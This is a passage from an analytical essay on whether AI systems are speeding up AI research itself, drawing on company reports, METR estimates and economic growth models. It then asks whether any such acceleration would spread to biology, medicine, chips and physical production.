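AI research differs from drug research mainly in what determines how long an experiment takes. A better training algorithm can shorten the next training run, and a company can shorten it further by using more chips, whereas a better drug design doesn't make fractures happen sooner in a trial's comparison group. AI research can therefore directly reduce some of its own delays, while biology does so only indirectly, by inventing better instruments or finding markers that reveal disease earlier.

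AI experiments are also much easier to repeat and measure. Researchers can copy a model exactly, change one component and record every step, so they needn't lose information as Amodei's protein measurements did. Small versions of an experiment take little compute, and researchers can run thousands of them in parallel if they have the chips. A clinical trial, by contrast, needs thousands of volunteers, each of whom can take part in only a limited number of trials at once.

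Another difference is that an AI company, unlike a drug developer, can usually start an experiment on its own chips without asking anyone's permission. Governments could change this. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which is nearly as long as training takes now. If training runs shortened to a month, a 60-day wait would take up two thirds of every round that produced such a model, and better software would not shorten the wait.

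## What AI systems have added to AI research and to laboratory science so far

The estimates of r come from research that people did with almost no help from AI. By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work at the companies that build them, so their effect on the pace of research should be directly visible. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they are measuring, and outsiders can check very few of these figures.

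### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In June 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

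Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative.

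In September, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, in the same data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

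OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Naam is much more pessimistic about OpenAI's data. The models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's benchmark of software tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about three hours.

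Naam grants that the two sets of tasks are different. OpenAI's researchers may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length. So the flat line is weak evidence that the models stopped improving and better evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how long AI can work alone on real research. A system that built its own successor would have to work alone for months.

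### From more code to more progress

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that nobody knows how to convert this share into a speedup. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading other people's work and waiting for results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the engineer finishes the week's work only one and a half times as fast.

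At Anthropic, Claude produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Staff also generated far more ideas and prototypes than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has Claude check every code change, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far AI's effect on coding carries through to released software. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their work, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. That is up to 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. This is only an illustration, because the study didn't cover AI research and some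 of Anthropic's code is for experiments that nobody intends to release. But it shows how code could increase eightfold while the pace of progress rises much less.

Staff estimates can also be wrong because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent of the time. Much better tools have since replaced the ones they used, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because Anthropic asks its staff for the same kind of estimate.

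METR (2026) made this criticism in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

A direct way to avoid these problems is to measure whether the models themselves improve faster. Anthropic's published answer changed during the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the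 September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the later documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before is only slightly higher than Anthropic's own. It compares growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

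The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices made in the analysis, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

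METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which would mean AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Most of this came from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous work.

The evidence depends on unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, which was a reasonable reading of the public data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by exactly how much. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions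 by saying that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but without those details everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

Staff using the best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If people became 12 times as fast at work that used to take 46 per cent of the time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.7 times as fast. If that work took no time at all, research would go about 1.85 times as fast.

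On that reading, Anthropic would already be close to a ceiling. But METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion. The other reading is that the staff greatly overestimate their productivity, in which case the figure of 1.7 is not evidence for or against a ceiling.

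Doubling the pace is a large change, but it doesn't make the acceleration self-sustaining. Anthropic was still adding computing power, and a company that moved from one steady pace to a faster one would produce the same figures for a year. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely without ruling it out.

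### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The calculation is easiest to follow in doublings:

1. AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, and research effort also triples each year. So r is 1, and doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
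2. Across many models, each doubling of the effective computation used in training adds about 4.5 points to the index. If better algorithms are as good as more chips, doubling efficiency also adds 4.5 points.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again. This requires roughly 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

They then compare this threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made research staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15 per cent per point, 16 points would have made them more than nine times as productive.

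So the feedback appears to be a little more than half as strong as it would need to be. In September, Naam estimated that it was much weaker and would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger.

The 15 per cent threshold depends on r, the most uncertain number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software improves, and the table shows the threshold each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

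| What the efficiency estimate covers | Growth per year | r | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, at the scale of leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Training, the value used in the calculation | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. The second step is also doubtful because the largest algorithmic gains have come with larger computers. If better algorithms add fewer than 4.5 points per doubling on a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is higher in every row.

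The 9 per cent figure is no more reliable. It rests on the staff's own estimates of a fourfold gain in their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Those estimates are for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. Research also needs experimental compute, so total research effort rose by less than staff productivity.

However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points may have been worth more. Staff told METR that the latest internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If the newer model scores fewer than five points higher, the gain is more than 15 per cent per point. But this comparison relies on the polls that METR considers very weak.

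Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that does not involve asking staff. Older estimates of the trade-off between using a better model and running more copies imply that one extra point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. How much those copies add to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which no company publishes. If the share were 10 per cent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. This result is much lower than 9 per cent, but the method uses data from 2023 and treats a better model as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones.

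### Judgement in research

The largest gains so far are in work with a fixed goal. Whether AI can also choose what to work on matters for the threshold, because if it can't, people could remain the bottleneck however easy the other work becomes.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model performs worse under a weak supervisor than when it trains on correct answers, and the task was to close this gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

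In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It asked various models what to do next, and Claude judged their suggestions knowing how the session had turned out. The best model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI could evidently have caught some mistakes, but the test doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researchers overall.

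An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had more discouraging results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have judged work on their own subject too harshly. Still, this research needs no laboratory, so a shortage of physical experiments can't explain the failures.

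Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that great ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research considerably without having good judgement of its own. The acceleration would not necessarily sustain itself, though, because each researcher can direct only a limited number of agents.

AI researchers disagree about what will happen next. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress from coding to doing AI research on its own, but their predictions diverged after that point. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies, who know more about unreleased systems but also have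 more incentive to believe in them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through workshops on self-improving AI, so the interviewees probably took the subject more seriously than most of the field.

Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, and METR's evidence from unreleased models fits that prediction. Forecasts of speed look less accurate. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is already close to triple, although METR measured a different quantity and only at one company.

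### Biology and medicine

There is less evidence from laboratories, and much of it concerns older AI. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain that. AI advice can't give beginners manual skill, but stronger models might give better advice, so the trial provides little evidence about what the models of late 2026 could do. It also tested whether beginners could carry out known procedures, rather than whether AI helps people make discoveries.

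In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to find a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude's contribution came after years of laboratory work by others. Even if we accept Anthropic's account, we can't judge from one case how much faster biologists now make discoveries.

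For medicines, the best evidence is the success rate in clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed Phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients. That is close to the usual rate, though very few of the drugs had reached Phase II. One interpretation is that AI has improved the design of molecules but not the understanding of disease, which would fit Teslo's complaint that AI learns mainly from animals and cells in dishes. But the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and companies designed those drugs with systems much weaker than the AI of 2026.

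### Mathematics

Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, has changed much faster. Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, he says, a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions, and OpenAI reported a proof that settles it. According to the Noahpinion post *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the best models can now solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős almost easily, including many that had been open for decades.

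This is the clearest evidence that extra intelligence can achieve a lot quickly when nothing has to happen in the physical world. The improvement came from better models, which companies developed mostly for other reasons, and not from the new theorems.

Patel argues that AI research will follow the same course. He thinks it resembles the mathematics that AI does best, where great persistence and a wide knowledge of techniques turn up many results that people missed, according to Noahpinion. The training-code test supports his view, as do the many small improvements that agents have found in contests to train language models quickly.

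The analogy is weaker for research that needs large experiments. Checking a proof takes little computation, whereas testing a new training method in a large model can take weeks on many thousands of chips. AI researchers also often have to decide whether a result is interesting, which no program can check. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues failed at this kind of work.

### Ease of checking, training data and time

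AI has therefore achieved most in mathematics and coding, less in open-ended AI research, and least, so far as anyone has measured, in medicine. This is roughly the order we would expect if physical inputs were the main obstacle, but other differences between these fields would produce much the same order.

The most important factor is how easily a computer can check an answer, since much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers are easy to check. Naam expects superhuman AI in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. Work in these fields also involves no waiting for physical experiments. Because easy checking and the absence of laboratory work usually occur together, comparing mathematics with medicine can't separate their effects.

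Cases where the two come apart are more useful.

| | A computer can check the answer | People have to judge, or wait for, the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory work | Proofs and faster code: very large gains | Open-ended AI research: moderate gains, with people directing |
| Laboratory work | Shapes of proteins: large gains, after decades of measurements | Whether a drug works in patients: no clear gain yet |

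Neither field in the first row needs a laboratory, but the gains are much larger where checking is automatic. In the second row, AlphaFold succeeded in a subject that depends entirely on physical measurements. Biologists had spent several decades determining the shapes of many proteins in laboratories, which gave the system examples to learn from and a clear test of its predictions. On this evidence, ease of checking explains at least as much of the difference in gains as physical work does. However, these four cases weren't chosen at random and can't settle the question, and AlphaFold is a specialised system rather than a general one.

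Physical work still has an indirect effect because it determines how much data exist. Producing more programming data takes only computing time, but biologists often don't record failed experiments, and new human data must be collected from patients. Some of the apparent lack of data in biology is therefore also a result of slow and expensive experiments.

The last difference is how long results take. An engineer can see within minutes whether an AI tool has helped, but drug trials take years, so the lack of new medicines by late 2026 is very weak evidence about how much AI will eventually add.

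A fairer comparison between AI research and laboratory science would use measures that respond quickly to AI in both fields, such as how many experiments a laboratory needs to answer a question with and without AI. METR has tried to measure something similar inside one AI company. A randomised trial with experienced biologists and current models could measure this in a laboratory without waiting for a drug to reach patients.

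## Whether faster progress in AI would carry over to the physical world

Even if AI research accelerates and the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, medicines, materials and machines may not improve faster. That would require the new AI to be good at the work of developing them, and the parts of that work AI can't do to keep up.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capabilities*, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. An AI that is good at making training code run faster can help build a successor that is even better at it, even if neither could plan a clinical trial. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms therefore does not include broad capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster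 and faster while the economy grew much as before.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms passes through to them. Suppose β is 0.8 with full feedback, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15 per cent. If each doubling also reduces the pass-through by 5 per cent, the growth rate of broad capabilities still rises by about 9 per cent per doubling. If each doubling reduces the pass-through by 20 per cent, that growth rate falls by about 8 per cent per doubling, even though algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating.

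There is some reason to expect AI progress to carry over less to the physical world as time goes on, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and other practical skills may require data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than across the board in the near term. They imagine solutions to old puzzles in mathematics, and advances in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, alongside slow progress in messier fields. So even a narrow acceleration could help physical innovation where much of the work is calculation.

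They admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. A narrow system optimized for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That would help most in fields such as biology, where data are scarce and expensive.

A narrow acceleration could also be short, a result that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total computation. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity can become only twice as efficient.

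In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers are equally consistent with AI's abilities still being narrow and with firms being slow to adopt it.

### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

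In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model how gains in one technology reach others, connecting software, chips, general research and economic output. Better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

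A simplified version shows how the pieces fit. Call the total amount of work that AI can do the *AI workforce*. It grows when software becomes more efficient, when a dollar buys more computing power, or when companies spend more on chips. Suppose AI supplies a share *f* of the research effort in some field. If the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent, research effort in that field rises by about *f* per cent, and the technology eventually improves by *f*/β per cent. Better software and chips then enlarge the AI workforce again. Growth explodes if the total gain is larger than the increase that started it:

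f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + e > 1

The first two terms are the technological loops, which automation makes larger and diminishing returns make smaller. The last term, *e*, is the economic loop. It is the percentage by which spending on chips rises when the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. AI contributes to it by producing goods and services directly, and by doing general research that raises productivity everywhere.

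In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and nothing else would bring the economy just to the threshold of explosive growth. Automating 20 per cent of chip research alone would also be enough, as would automating 13 per cent of the work in every sector. The simplified formula gives nearly the same thresholds if β is 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research, and workers earn two-thirds of all income.

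| What AI does | Software term | Chip term | Economic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% of chip research | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13% of the work in every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.32 |

Chips matter so much because their low β multiplies AI's contribution by five. The data end in 2014, and if β for chips has since risen to 0.4, the threshold for chip research alone doubles to 40 per cent.

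Davidson and colleagues simulate the case in the last row. When they fit the model to recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years. As with Ord's singular growth, nobody should expect a real economy to do this. The result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

The formula also suggests that little of this would reach the physical world at first. With AI doing 5 per cent of general research and a β of 3.1, a thousandfold increase in the AI workforce would eventually raise general technology by about 12 per cent. Output would rise by about two-thirds, mostly because of the larger AI workforce and the investment it pays for. The explosion would therefore be in software and chips for much of its course. Physical innovation would speed up substantially only once AI did far more than 5 per cent of the research behind it,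 or once the AI workforce had grown by many more orders of magnitude.

The simulation starts by assuming that AI does all software research, which was not true in 2026. The simplified version also generously assumes that AI can keep adding to research however few of the tasks it does, which in effect sets σ to one. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI work on a fifth of the tasks in chip research would raise research effort by only about 56 per cent, even if the people it replaced moved to the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues found that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That is a reasonable answer, but the forecast then depends on the speed of automation, which can't be estimated from the history of research productivity.

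### Why the more physical loops look stronger

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought reach a similar conclusion about chips by a rougher method. They estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

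For software, they use an r of about 1.2. For chip technology, they start from the historical r of about 5 and assume human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs behind it, which leaves an r of 3 for thinking alone. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, so they double the figure to 6. They then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are made first, and allow for a further reduction because experts believe current chip designs are approaching their limits.

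The reduction from 5 to 3 is the weak step, because it assumes that more thinking keeps producing better chips with the same test wafers and machines, only somewhat more slowly. If σ between thinking and equipment is below one, r for thinking alone has no fixed value and falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. Chip research could then stall for lack of experiments, just as AI research could.

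Chip production avoids this problem because robots are a physical input. Robots that can build more robots and everything else they need have an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

They add the values of r for the loops that operate together, so each new loop makes acceleration more likely. But the loops are not independent, because all three would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research. This makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible than they would be if the loops were independent.

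The more physical loops also have more room for improvement, but their delays are much longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, though by only two within the present type of chip. Production could grow by another five orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth.

They describe a gradual scenario in which software alone is too weak to speed up progress, so progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates slowly through chips and factories. In a bumpier scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until industry catches up. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

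Here, adding factories to the loop makes acceleration slower but more likely. If physical work were always the obstacle, it should make acceleration less likely. Whether the loop can produce the input it lacks therefore matters more than whether that input is physical. Robots could build laboratories and microscopes, but they could not increase the number of people who have a rare disease, make bones break sooner or vote for a new law.

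### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine what would happen once AI had taken over most cognitive work. They expect physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than AI, though their note is rough and they are less confident in it than in finished research. Robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of robots takes years.

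The process would begin with human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones while an AI told them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of about two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who switch to manual jobs. The estimate looks high, because the best firms owe their productivity to more than good instructions, and an office worker who moves to a factory needs a machine to work on.

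Robots would then replace the workers. The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, self-replicating factories might initially double in about a year. Growth would accelerate as robots became easier to make. Judging by how costs fell in other industries, they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table shows the resulting growth if the first doubling takes a year.

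| Doublings of robots before the growth rate doubles | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Never (no improvement in robots) | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar initial speed using official tables of what American industries buy from each other. It estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a LessWrong series that also uses such tables, argues that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. A reader objected that electronics need gold, and that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Davidson and Hadshar would answer that people have always found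 substitutes before a single resource capped economic growth.

These estimates agree on how fast a fully automated economy would grow, but they reveal little about when full automation would arrive. Full automation would require machines to mine, transport, assemble and repair everything that goes into a factory. As long as people still did some of this work, robots would not be fully self-replicating, as the calculation assumes they are.

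Robots matter for physical innovation mostly because they could raise *K*, the supply of laboratories and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of technology to accelerate only once the industrial expansion has begun, because until then researchers will lack the infrastructure for experiments. With a thousand times as many laboratories, AI could test a thousand times as many battery materials at once, but the extra laboratories would not shorten a ten-year ageing test. Materials science would probably benefit earlier than medicine, because machines can make more alloy samples, while medical trials need human volunteers.

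### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti agree that automation can speed up further automation, but expect it to accelerate growth much more slowly. They divide production into tasks that people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, and they call the scarce tasks that limit total output *weak links*. If software makes up 2 per cent of an economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, unlimited free software raises output by only about 2 per cent.

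Research has weak links too. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth won't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on the American economy since 1950. They find that machines became more productive at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If machines had continued to improve but taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This supports the concern about narrow capabilities, because it suggests that machines which keep improving at the same tasks eventually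 add little.

The result depends on knowing which tasks became automated and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for this information, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their paper is preliminary, and they warn its numbers may change.

They then simulate the future, including the automation of research. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. The figures may describe different scenarios, but all of these dates are imprecise.

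Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's forecast is too low. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he or she expects automation to happen earlier than their model allows.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do their tasks almost without limit, and people do the rest. If the share of tasks left to people halves, each of those tasks gets twice as many people and half as many tasks hold production back, so output can rise fourfold. The table shows how quickly the human share must shrink to produce each growth rate if people do not become more productive at the tasks they keep.

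| Economic growth per year | Time for the human share of tasks to halve |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56 years |
| 13% | 11 years |
| 30% | 5 years |

A person can accept the weak-link argument and still expect very fast growth. The historical pace of automation is the best evidence available, but engineers had to design most past machines for one task at a time. A general AI that could learn many jobs would break that pattern, at least for work on a computer. The historical pace is a better guide for physical tasks until capable robots exist. The weak-link argument is therefore strongest for innovation that needs manual work, machines and patients.

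### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a further delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. People and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit, which limits the speed of adoption however quickly the methods improve. For example, factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and train their workers to take advantage of them.

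This argument is strong for productivity but weaker for discovery. A few laboratories could use AI to find a better battery long before most companies had learnt to use AI. Adoption matters more at the later stages of innovation, when manufacturers must build production lines and customers must trust the result. It also affects discovery indirectly, because engineers learn about a technology's faults from its users.

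Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can operate within a single AI company. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train a better model. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors supply most of their money. AI can therefore progress rapidly even if it spreads slowly through the economy, at least until investors stop funding it. Local resistance could stop the loop sooner, since American developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of data-centre projects over three years.

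New firms might also organise themselves around AI from the start instead of rearranging an old business. But a new drug company still has to deal with the same hospitals and regulators as an old one.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years is a good test of these arguments because it is a definite claim about a physical science. The progress he forecasts includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. Biology would have to move ten times as fast as usual, but the world economy wouldn't have to grow explosively, and most businesses wouldn't have to adopt AI.

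The standard model gives a rough idea of the research effort required. Nobody has a reliable β for medicine, but if it resembles the economy as a whole, with a β of 3.1 and progress of 1.5 per cent a year, fifty years of progress amounts to about one doubling. To achieve that in five years, research effort would have to rise tenfold at once and about a hundredfold by the end, because ideas get harder to find along the way. For a century of progress in ten years, effort would have to end roughly a thousand times as high. If β were 1, a twentyfold rise would be enough to achieve fifty years of progress in five.

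AI could plausibly supply a thousand times as much thinking, but the forecast fails if laboratories and trials remain a fixed and essential part of the work. Amodei counts on better tools, and robots could later add laboratories. In the middle case of the robot table, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years once robots can build nearly everything they need, but they might not reach that point until well into Amodei's decade.

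Weak links, such as clinical trials, are a harder problem. Within five years, a drug that AI designed in the first year might just finish a large osteoporosis trial, but almost no drug designed later would. Ten years would allow about two rounds of trials, so researchers could learn from one generation of drugs before testing the next.

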